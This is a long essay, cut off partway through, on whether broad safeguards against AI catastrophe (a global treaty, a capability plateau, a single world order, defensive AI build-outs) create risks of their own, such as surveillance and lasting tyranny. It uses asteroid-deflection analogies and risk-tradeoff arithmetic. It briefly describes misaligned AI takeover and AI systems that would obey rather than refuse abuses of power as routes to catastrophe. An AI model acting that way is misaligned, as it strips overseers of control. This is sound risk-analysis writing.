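# Safeguards against AI catastrophe that create catastrophic risks of their own

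## What a common defeater is and how it can create a danger of its own

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe in more than one way. AI systems might take control, a terrorist group might use them to design a pathogen, or a state might go to war to keep a rival from getting advanced AI first. Most safety measures deal with one of these routes. A common defeater (or common-mode defeater) is a single condition that would block all or nearly all of the routes at once. The usual candidates are strong coordination among the world's governments, a lasting halt in AI progress, a single global order established early, and defences strong enough to cope with whatever AI makes possible.

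Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to decide how much credit these conditions deserve. This is harder because the conditions can create dangers of their own. An authority that can stop AI development everywhere can also stop many other activities, and halting development leaves the world's other dangers in place. Risk analysts distinguish the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, from countervailing risks, which the measure itself creates or increases. Both have to be judged against a baseline, which is what would happen, and with what risks, without the measure.

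### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Asteroid defence is one example. In *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, published in *Nature* in 1994, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, which they published the same year, gives the full argument. They estimated that the impact of an asteroid more than about 1.5 kilometres across would end agriculture for a time and probably kill over a billion people. The favoured defence was to push such an asteroid off course with a series of nuclear explosions. Steering a harmless asteroid into the Earth is harder than steering a dangerous one away, but not by orders of magnitude. They estimated that about 60 megatons would be enough to redirect one known asteroid, 1991 OA, with an opportunity in 2070. Once astronomers had catalogued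 the 2,000 or so large asteroids that cross Earth's orbit, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one.

Impacts of this size come roughly once in 500,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in 5,000. Nobody can calculate the chance that a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless crew will misuse the deflector in the same century, but Sagan and Ostro thought it was probably much higher. If it is higher at all, even a perfect shield adds more danger than it removes. They advised paying for the telescopes (about $300 million over 30 years) and putting off the deflector until the telescopes found a target, since there would probably be decades of warning. They admitted that this plan does not suit long-period comets, which give only months of warning. Later writers have doubted the threat of misuse, and Founders Pledge argued in *Why we don't worry about asteroid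 weapons* that such weapons are not a serious concern.

Sagan also told the story, recounted in *Skeptic* magazine, of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had been protecting the city, and once it was gone, their enemies destroyed Camarina. Safeguards against AI can create danger by removing a protection, as draining the marsh did, or by supplying a dangerous power, as the deflector does.

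The asteroid case does not settle the AI case, because its baseline risk is tiny and little is lost by waiting, and people who fear AI believe that neither is true of AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a roughly 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, and argue that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. With a baseline that high, a safeguard could carry a considerable risk of its own and still be worth having.

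### Why blocking every route matters so much

The disjunctive case is the argument that AI catastrophe is likely because many separate routes lead to it and any one is enough. Nate Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, used it to defend his estimate that the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes is above 90%. In his view, only a narrow range of possible outcomes avoids ruin.

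A route is one distinct way in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Four come up again and again:

- In misaligned AI takeover, systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity.
- In misuse, people turn AI to biological or cyber attack. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, singles out bioweapons because many would-be attackers could get the materials and lack mainly the knowledge.
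- In AI-driven war, states strike early to stop a rival's AI programme, or AI undermines nuclear deterrence, for instance by making hidden missiles and submarines easier to find.
- In a seizure of power, a few people use AI to rule everyone else. Human officials can leak, refuse or resign when a government goes after its opponents, and Barak's worry is that AI systems in their place would not.

Solving alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, removes only the first item on that list. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this point about a similar list of five dangers and adds that each can return at later stages of development after being avoided once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also rejects the view that everything depends on alignment.

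Some invented numbers show what this does to the total. Let $p_i$ be the chance that route $i$ ends in catastrophe. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance of occurring, the total risk is about 34%. Closing one route with certainty lowers the total to 27%. A common defeater is a condition that blocks all four routes, and a 50% chance that it holds lowers the total from 34% to 17%, more than twice the reduction from closing one route.

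Real routes are not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that competition can weaken safeguards against accidents, and that misuse can involve autonomous systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that making some routes less likely may make others more likely. For example, an AI that reliably obeys is less likely to take over but more useful to a dictator. Such links change the 34%, but the defeater still halves the risk because it acts on the total, however the routes combine. A modest disagreement about common defeaters can therefore produce a large disagreement about overall risk, and a mistake in crediting them is serious.

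### Existential catastrophe is wider than extinction

Comparing a defeater's own danger with that of an AI takeover requires a standard that covers both. Extinction is too narrow, since a permanent tyranny could leave billions alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If either outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe.

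Bostrom divides these outcomes into four classes according to whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity; his examples include a collapse without recovery and a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved and that nobody can put right. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently destroy them. A defeater that prevents extinction could still leave humanity in permanent stagnation or flawed realisation.

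The word "permanent" is a strict requirement. Bostrom's chart of risks places an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential class. A ten-year pause in AI, or a dictatorship that falls after fifty years, is also not an existential catastrophe by this standard, whatever other harm it does. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible, so a claim of permanence needs a separate explanation of why every route to recovery will stay closed. Bostrom doubts that plateaus last. He argues that the longer the period considered, the more likely a plateau is to end, either by rising to maturity or by falling into collapse.

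Whether humanity goes extinct or stagnates is a question of fact, but whether a future is flawed is a value judgement, so people who disagree about values will disagree about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom also allows that one existential catastrophe could be worth having if it prevented a worse one, so proving that a defeater leads to permanent stagnation would not by itself show that humanity should avoid the defeater.

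### Four candidate defeaters

The most detailed plan for worldwide coordination is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on AI risk. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a level that some openly available models of 2025 had already passed. The treaty would also keep all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. Its main aim is to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but a halt would also limit misuse and keep AI from destabilising relations between states. The treaty creates a danger of its own because the same inspectors and records could be used for surveillance and tyranny. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is greater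 on the present course, which might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

A plateau is a lasting halt or near-halt in the growth of AI capabilities, whatever the cause. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe two kinds: a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard, and a cultural one, where humanity bans the work. Their definition of a technical plateau requires that neither terrorists nor rogue AI could destroy humanity with the systems that exist. A plateau would defeat otherwise very different routes to catastrophe, because they share the premise that AI will become far more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their own five routes share it. A treaty is one way to bring about a plateau, so the first two candidates overlap, but a technical plateau needs no enforcement. Its danger is that humanity would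 go on facing pandemics, nuclear weapons and other threats without tools that further progress might have supplied.

Stabilisation under one order means that a single authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton, settles the world's direction early. With no rivals, there is no race to build AI carelessly and no great-power war over it. Bostrom sees advantages in this, because a humanity that splinters into competing factions might never reunite and might squander its potential. The danger is lock-in, a state of the world that becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, considers a single global AI project as a cure for racing and warns of permanent consolidation of power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists concentrated power and value lock-in among the risks of AI, alongside misuse and misalignment. A single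 order would itself concentrate power, so it might prevent a later seizure of power only because one had already happened.

A defensive build-out is the large-scale deployment of AI to protect against cyberattack, biological attack, war or dangerous AI. It is meant to make the world able to live with powerful AI rather than keep such AI from existing. Barak expects AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity over the long run, since it makes fixing and monitoring software cheap, but is less sure about biology. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies will favour attack, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may gain the advantage first. If the build-out succeeds, its danger comes from the power of the defences. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine states that put millions of drones in charge of their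 borders, with fixed rules for retaliation. One violation triggers a response that sets off further retaliation, and the exchange grows into a war that kills almost everyone. The scenario is fictional and has no probability attached, but it shows how a purely defensive system could produce the outcome it was designed to prevent.

Critch and Tsimerman also offer a general reason why safeguards this broad tend to be dangerous. They point out that any means of preventing human extinction requires that the power to prevent it exist somewhere, in one place or in many. Barak describes the resulting tradeoff between control and distribution, in which restricting access to AI helps prevent misuse but increases the concentration of power, and spreading access does the reverse. This reasoning applies only to safeguards that people have to build and run, which excludes a technical plateau.

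### Absence, leakage and backfire

A common defeater can disappoint in three ways, and discussions of AI risk often run them together.

A safeguard may never be put in place, which would leave the risk it targets roughly unchanged. Cappelen and his co-authors give three reasons why a global ban on AI may never happen: governments do not agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, the rewards for building it are enormous, and each developer knows that rivals will carry on if it stops. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

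A common defeater may be put in place but fail to hold completely. A treaty could be in force while a country outside it, or a secret project inside it, keeps developing AI. The treaty could also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and the treaty requires no monitoring below 10<sup>22</sup>. This is why it bans research as well as large training runs. A partial failure can even bring back the target risk in a worse form, for example if computing power accumulates during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

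A common defeater may also work and cause a different catastrophe. The treaty could hold for centuries without anyone building a superintelligence, while the council that runs it stops answering to anyone and cannot be removed. Every route from AI to disaster would be closed, but humanity would still have lost its future. Sagan and Ostro saw this kind of backfire in an asteroid deflector that works exactly as designed.

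Remedies for leakage can make backfire worse. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They call monitoring these computers morally undesirable, even if it proved feasible. A treaty that required such monitoring would reduce leakage but put everyone under surveillance.

Backfire is also easy to miss in a risk estimate. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each of four layers of safety fails, and one of the layers is a ban on AI research. They mention that rulers could impose a ban to entrench their own authority. Their definition of doom covers extinction, near-extinction and domination by AI systems, so a world under those rulers counts as survival. That is correct for the question they ask, which is whether AI destroys humanity, but the ban may deserve much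 less credit if the question is the wider one of whether humanity keeps its future. How much less depends on how likely rulers are to impose a ban for this purpose and how bad the result would be.

Several kinds of evidence can help assess whether a safeguard would create a catastrophic risk of its own. Risk accounting shows how a given chance of backfire should change the total risk, but that chance has to be estimated by other means. Philosophical argument can test whether a feared mechanism makes sense and help judge which of two bad futures is worse. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about growth, hazard or competition, and are only as good as those assumptions. Past attempts to control risk have sometimes done harm, but on a smaller scale and never, so far, permanently for the whole world. Existing surveillance systems and AI restrictions show how people use such powers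 and get around them, and tests and incidents show the same for defensive AI. Expert surveys and forecasts put numbers on outcomes nobody has observed, so the numbers reflect what people believe, not how often those outcomes occur.

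## How to count a safeguard that carries its own risk

Health and environmental regulators faced this problem long before it came up for AI. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators tend to look at one danger at a time and so overlook the dangers their own rules create. They proposed risk tradeoff analysis, which means estimating both how far a policy lowers the target risk and what countervailing risks it brings, then judging the policy by the net result.

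Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, compares regulation to medicine. He cites a Harvard study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York State, which found that care itself injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays and that about one in seven of those injuries was fatal. A hospital could avoid causing any harm only by treating no one, but if it ignored side effects it would kill patients it could have saved. Wiener advises regulators to maximize the difference between the risk they remove and the risk they add.

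### Four kinds of countervailing risk

Graham and Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | *Offset*: a ban on the sweetener cyclamate, a suspected carcinogen, led consumers to saccharin, which also came under suspicion | *Transfer*: early airbags saved adults in crashes but killed some children |
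| **Different kind of harm** | *Substitution*: a flame retardant in children's pyjamas protected them from fire but raised their risk of cancer | *Transformation*: removing asbestos protects a building's occupants from cancer but can injure the workers who remove it |

The common defeaters can fall into more than one category, depending on which route to catastrophe a person has in mind. Worldwide coordination risks tyranny by the people who run the treaty. For someone who fears an AI takeover, that is a substitution, because it is a different harm to the same population. For someone who fears that a few people will use AI to seize power, it is an offset, because it is the same harm. A single global order is an offset for the same reason. It is also a transformation, because it risks fixing values permanently, which would mostly harm people who are not yet born.

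A plateau is mainly a substitution, because its danger is the loss of AI's help against other threats. Wiener counts a lost benefit as a risk. His example is a ban on asbestos, which might cause more road deaths because asbestos makes good brake linings. He does not count the general cost of a policy, such as lost income that people might have spent on their health. On his view, a plateau's countervailing risk includes the loss of vaccines that AI would have supplied, but not the ill health that comes from slower economic growth.

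A defensive build-out is an offset if automated defences start a war, because AI-driven war is one of the dangers it was meant to prevent. It could also transfer risk if attackers who cannot breach a well-defended country attack a poorer one instead.

Whether anyone notices the new risk depends partly on who bears it. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), Daniel Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, singles out its account of "omitted voices", people outside a regulator's responsibility whose losses are easy to disregard. Future generations are an extreme case. Graham and Wiener blamed such oversights largely on the division of government into agencies that each watch one risk, but they refused to recommend a single powerful body, a "physician king", to settle every tradeoff. Esty thought them too timid and preferred a small central group of experts. Their caution is more persuasive at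 world scale, because a body with that much power would itself be a serious countervailing risk.

Some changes reduce both risks at once, and Graham and Wiener called these risk-superior moves. Wiener cites official figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children by 1997. Weaker airbags would have killed fewer children but saved fewer adults. Wiener describes this choice as a move along a frontier, where more protection against one risk means less against the other. Putting children in the back or using airbags that adjust to the person in the seat shifts the whole frontier outwards.

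The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose involves a tradeoff between catching secret AI work and limiting surveillance. An inspection method that reliably detects forbidden training runs and reveals nothing else about a computer's activity might be a risk-superior change.

### How large the side effects turn out to be

Identifying a countervailing risk does not show how large it is. One chapter of *Risk vs. Risk* concludes that putting less chlorine in drinking water would probably cause more harm from infectious disease than it would prevent from cancer. Another finds that the cancer risk from pollutants in fish is tiny compared with the heart benefits of eating fish. Wiener warns that people exaggerate some of the tradeoffs on his own list, and he is almost sure that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm.

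People who dislike a safeguard for other reasons have a motive to stress its side effects. In 1999, opponents of stricter American limits on ozone argued that ground-level ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, and a federal appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to consider this. The agency concluded that the harm from extra ultraviolet light was negligible compared with the health benefits of stricter limits, although some economists thought it had given the evidence of harm too little weight.

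In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz use the ozone case to argue more broadly that the method counts the bad side effects of regulation and ignores the good ones. Limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, cleaned the air and also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener replies in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020) that the 1995 book had already called for counting such benefits. Common defeaters may also have good side effects. Defences against engineered pathogens would help against natural ones, and governments that learned to cooperate on AI might cooperate better on nuclear weapons. A fair estimate of a defeater's own risk subtracts these benefits.

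### Baum's analysis of nuclear asteroid deflection

Most of Graham and Wiener's cases concern everyday hazards. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019), Seth Baum applied the method to a global catastrophe. He asked how a plan to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would affect the risk of war, whereas Sagan and Ostro had worried that someone might steer an asteroid into the Earth.

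Baum counted only the asteroid risk that would remain after other methods were used. If space agencies also have non-nuclear ways to push an asteroid, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare but very severe. He also considered how a nuclear deflection programme might affect disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in conflict. It might, for instance, give states a reason to keep weapons they would otherwise dismantle. It is unclear whether that would be bad, because nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also make one less likely. Baum therefore could not even establish whether the programme would raise or lower the risk of violent conflict.

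He reached no firm conclusion about the total risk. In an account of the paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs, he judges that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall, but says he has low confidence in this. His later paper *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions* also finds that the total risk might rise and that the effect is hard to assess. It adds a possible benefit, which is that planetary defence could serve as a model for dealing with other global risks.

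Asteroid impact is perhaps the best-measured global catastrophic risk, yet the analysis still stalled because the political side could not be measured. For AI, both sides are uncertain. Baum lists global government as a similar tradeoff, which might improve cooperation but might also lead to repressive totalitarianism. His method can help show which quantities matter in such cases and how they combine.

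### The arithmetic of a common defeater

A defeater can fail to hold, leave some of the old risk in place, or add new risk, so a full account must measure all three. Let $P_0$ be the total risk of existential catastrophe over some period if the defeater does not hold, and let $d$ be the chance that it holds. If it holds, let $r$ be the old risk that remains and $q$ the new risk that it adds.

The remaining risk $r$ is rarely zero. Kate Vredenburgh makes this point about a technical plateau in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. Even if AI stops improving, existing systems could spread through finance, government and the armed forces and gradually weaken them, until society collapses from a shock it would once have absorbed.

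The calculation has two branches. With probability $1-d$ the defeater does not hold and humanity faces the full risk, which contributes $(1-d)P_0$. With probability $d$ it holds, and humanity must then escape both the old risk and the new one. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is $(1-r)(1-q)$, so the chance of suffering at least one is $1-(1-r)(1-q)$. Adding the branches gives

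$$P = (1-d)P_0 + d\,[1-(1-r)(1-q)].$$

Some numbers, invented for illustration, show how much this matters. Let the risk without the defeater be 30% and the chance that the defeater holds be 40%. A perfect defeater, with no leaks and no side effects, would lower the total to $0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.18$. Now suppose that 2% of risk remains when it holds and that it adds a 10% risk of its own. Then

$$P = 0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times [1 - 0.98 \times 0.90] = 0.18 + 0.4 \times 0.118 \approx 0.227.$$

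The defeater lowers the total by about 7.3 percentage points, 39% less than the 12 points a perfect one would achieve. Most of this shortfall comes from the new risk. The leak alone would reduce the benefit by less than 7%.

Setting the risk with the defeater equal to the risk without it gives the largest $q$ that is still acceptable:

$$q < \frac{P_0 - r}{1 - r}.$$

With the numbers above, the limit is about 29%, whatever the chance $d$. A defeater that is unlikely to hold deserves less credit, but that does not change whether humanity would be better off if it held. The limit depends heavily on the baseline. If $P_0$ were 10%, like the extinction risk Scher and colleagues start from, the limit would be about 8%, and a defeater with a 10% risk of its own would do more harm than good.

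All this assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. That is true of a technical plateau, which nobody has to attempt, but an attempt at a treaty might leave the world worse off. If a pause collapses, developers could suddenly use the computing power that built up during it, and states that feel cheated might race harder than before. People may also take less care because they think a rule protects them, which Rascoff and Revesz call a lulling effect.

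Suppose a failed attempt raises the risk from 30% to 35%. The total risk becomes $0.6 \times 0.35 + 0.0472 \approx 0.257$, and the reduction shrinks to about 4.3 points. If failure raised the risk to about 42%, the attempt would not reduce the total risk on average.

Here the chance of success does matter. If the treaty had only a 10% chance of holding, a rise in risk of about 2 points after failure would cancel its whole benefit. A safeguard well worth having may therefore not be worth attempting if the attempt is likely to fail and failure does damage.

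So far every catastrophe has counted equally. People who think that one outcome is worse than another can replace probability with expected loss, which multiplies the chance of each outcome by how bad it is. Let the old catastrophe count as 1 and the new one as $w$. If both occur, count only the old one. Then

$$L = (1-d)P_0 + d\,[r + (1-r)\,w\,q].$$

If the new catastrophe is half as bad as the old, the expected loss in the original example is about 0.208, and the defeater provides 77% of the benefit of a perfect one. If it is twice as bad, the loss is about 0.266. If it is a little under three times as bad, the defeater has no net benefit. The severity of a lasting tyranny relative to an AI takeover can therefore matter as much as the probability of the tyranny.

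### Getting the baseline right

Lists of routes to AI catastrophe usually include a seizure of power, so $P_0$ already contains some risk of tyranny. An analyst can easily count that risk twice. Suppose the chance of a lasting tyranny is 6% without a treaty and 10% with one. The analyst can put the whole 10% into $q$ and leave tyranny out of $r$, or she can keep the 6% in $r$ and put only the increase of about 4 points into $q$. If she keeps the 6% in $r$ and also puts 10% into $q$, her estimate of the tyranny risk under the treaty rises from 10% to more than 15%.

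The treaty is responsible only for the increase in risk over the baseline. Wiener makes the same correction in the asbestos case, counting only the danger to the workers beyond what they would have faced in the jobs they would otherwise have had. After this correction, a safeguard may even turn out to reduce the risk it seemed to add. If Scher and colleagues are right that tyranny is more likely without their treaty, the treaty should be counted as reducing that risk.

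A more basic mistake is to compare a safeguard with a world free of risk, since any danger at all then looks like a reason to reject it. The reverse mistake is to assume that a world without advanced AI is safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and it classes the scenario in which transformative AI never arrives as benign. That is reasonable when calculating the danger from AI, but a calculation of humanity's total risk would also need to include, in that scenario, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that advanced AI might have helped to prevent. If these threats carried a 5% risk over a century without advanced AI and a 3% risk with its help, its absence would add 2 percentage points to the risk from them.

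Estimates of AI risk can also already account for the safeguard. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of AI catastrophe may have allowed for the chance that governments step in, for example with a treaty. If so, an analyst who uses that 20% as $P_0$ and then subtracts the effect of a treaty counts it twice. $P_0$ has to be the risk if the treaty does not hold, which is usually higher than the forecaster's overall figure.

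All four quantities must also cover the same period. *The Economics of p(doom)* requires a stated time horizon for this reason. Suppose the council running a treaty has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Then $q$ is about 1% over ten years but 9.5% over a century. The treaty is also less likely to hold for a century than for ten years.

Published risk estimates cover different periods and define catastrophe differently. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, and outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic. Those estimates can't sensibly be compared with the chance of a tyranny that lasts for centuries.

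### When the quantities depend on each other

The formula treats the remaining risk and the new risk as independent once the defeater holds. This hardly matters when the numbers are small. In the original example, the total would stay between 22% and 22.8% no matter how the two risks were related.

A link between the chance that a defeater holds and the danger it would avert matters much more. Governments that can agree on a treaty are probably also less likely to race or go to war over AI. Suppose that a treaty holds only if governments are cooperative, which has a 40% chance. Without it the risk would be 15% in a cooperative world and 40% in an uncooperative one, so the average is still 30%. The total with the treaty is

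$$0.6 \times 0.40 + 0.4 \times 0.118 \approx 0.287.$$

The treaty now lowers the risk by only 1.3 points, compared with 7.3 in the original example, because it holds mainly in the cases where it is least needed.

The link could also run the other way. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is more likely to lead to a ban than careful reflection is. If accidents happen mainly in worlds where AI is dangerous, bans will tend to appear where they are most useful. If the risk is 45% in the worlds that get a ban and 20% in the others, the average is again 30%, but the ban lowers it by more than 13 points. An estimate of how likely a defeater is to hold is therefore incomplete without the circumstances in which it would hold.

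Counting several safeguards together raises a similar problem. If a treaty and a defensive build-out each have a 40% chance of holding, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 36%. If they depend on the same conditions, such as competent governments that trust each other, that chance could be as high as 60%. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together when they rely on the same institutions, communications or infrastructure, so the number of safeguards matters less than what they depend on.

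### Whether irreversibility should override expected loss

Some people would object to this calculation because nobody knows any of the four quantities, and multiplying guesses may seem reckless if a mistake would be permanent. The precautionary principle offers an alternative. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in *Precautions & nature*, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the stronger versions that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), people who create a possible risk bear the burden of proof. Under these versions, AI developers would have to show that their systems are safe, even if stopping the developers might lead to tyranny.

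Wiener gives a good reason to treat existential risks differently from ordinary ones. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but he argues that they cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson or the damage would be beyond repair. He concludes that the case for acting in advance is strongest for these risks. But he adds that the precautions can create catastrophic risks too, and that someone still has to weigh those risks against the ones they are meant to prevent.

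In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein makes a more sweeping objection to the principle. He argues that there are risks on all sides, so a person who tried to take precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. His objection applies here because extinction and a tyranny that lasts forever are both irreversible. If a small chance of permanent loss were enough to forbid a policy, it would forbid both building advanced AI and creating a world authority able to stop it.

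Vredenburgh raises a different difficulty, which is that the precautionary principle doesn't determine whether to judge AI systems one at a time or as a series. The principle will probably allow each new system, because it adds very little to the total risk and may bring large benefits, but will probably forbid the whole series, which may add a great deal of risk. The same problem would arise with a treaty, since each small extension of its inspectors' powers might look harmless, although together the extensions could make the inspectors impossible to remove.

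Cautious estimates can lead to worse decisions than best guesses if they are applied to only one side of a comparison. A National Academies chapter on risk assessment argues that a policy should be judged by its net reduction in risk, and that one-sided caution can lead people to accept a large risk in place of a small one. In the original example, a cautious analyst might raise the defeater's own risk from 10% to 30% and leave the baseline at 30%. The total risk with the defeater would then be 31.4%, which is higher than the baseline, so she would reject a safeguard that, on her best guesses, would have cut the risk from 30% to about 12%.

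Supporters of expected loss do not have to place unlimited value on the distant future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies a good deal of spending to prevent catastrophes. They think an argument from the value of all future generations goes too far for democratic governments, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

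The precautionary view is most convincing when only one option risks an irreversible outcome. A ten-year pause that ends automatically need not do permanent harm even if it is a mistake, but an AI takeover cannot be corrected. A cautious person therefore has good reason to prefer the pause, even without reliable probabilities. That reason is weaker if the pause is hard to end, or if ending it would release a dangerous backlog of computing power. It disappears if the safeguard is itself permanent, as a single global order might be.

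Uncertainty about the numbers is a weaker objection, because a decision often needs only a rough comparison. If the baseline is 30% and the leak is 2%, it doesn't matter whether a treaty's own risk is 3% or 15%, because both are well below the limit of 29%. If the baseline is instead 10%, the limit is 8%, which falls between those two figures, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can yet estimate well.

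## The argument that worldwide coordination leads to surveillance and tyranny

Opponents of a global AI treaty often object that it would lead to mass surveillance and then to tyranny. If they are right, lasting tyranny would account for most of $q$, the new risk that the treaty adds. Their argument has four steps:

1. A lasting halt in dangerous AI work requires a worldwide authority that no country can defy.
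2. As AI becomes cheaper to build, the authority has to watch more people more closely.
3. Someone uses the authority's powers to take total control.
4. The regime lasts, because nothing that ended earlier tyrannies is left to end it.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 6%, low enough for a treaty to be worth having even if the baseline risk is only 10%. If each has an 80% chance, the risk is 41%, too high to justify a treaty even if the baseline risk is 30%.

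This outcome is usually called stable totalitarianism, meaning total political control by a regime that can last for centuries or longer. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing a career, ranks it somewhat below the most pressing problems because several unlikely things would have to happen, such as a regime dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself.

### Why earlier totalitarian regimes ended

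In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan made a detailed case for the last step. A totalitarian government, as he describes it, wants to remake its subjects as well as rule them, so it takes over the economy and the press and relies on police terror. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asked whether they were bound to fail or the world was lucky.

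Caplan found little sign that misery brings totalitarian regimes down. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while millions starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, change came after the tyrant died and new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thinks they lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by closing its borders, but then it stops learning from other countries and eventually becomes too weak to resist them.

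New technology and world government could remove these weaknesses. Brain scans or genetic tests might let a regime identify secret sceptics and keep them out of its leadership, and life-extending medicine might keep one ruler in power indefinitely. A world government would have no freer country for its officials to envy and no rival to overtake it, so it could stagnate without putting its rule at risk.

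The historical evidence for this is thin. Caplan admits there are few cases and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. North Korea, his example of a closed regime, has since passed power to a third generation of the same family, which suggests that a regime can sometimes manage succession without new technology.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. The later Soviet Union kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the real threat to the regime was hidden doubt among senior officials, which cameras would not expose. He thinks the survival of independent countries matters most. An AI treaty would leave the world's governments and their different political systems in place, so people could still compare them.

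The treaty would become dangerous in Caplan's sense if it grew into a world government. He expects something like this from environmental agreements, because a global agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and political union might follow. AI affects at least as many industries as environmental policy does. But his main example of gradual union is the European Union, which has taken over a good deal of national policy without becoming a tyranny. He expects a world government to begin democratically too, and sees "at least a modest probability" that it would later turn totalitarian. His personal guess is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world state will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more.

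Caplan also warns about the mood in which people create such powers, observing that totalitarian movements all claim that the world faces a grave danger and must make great sacrifices to escape it. Campaigners against AI risk say something similar, and he would advise them that moderation and inaction have a better record than people think. But he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. His advice therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is without such action, which his history of tyranny cannot establish.

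### When safety seems to require watching everyone

People who oppose tyranny might still build the tools for it. Bostrom explains why in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful, but no black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

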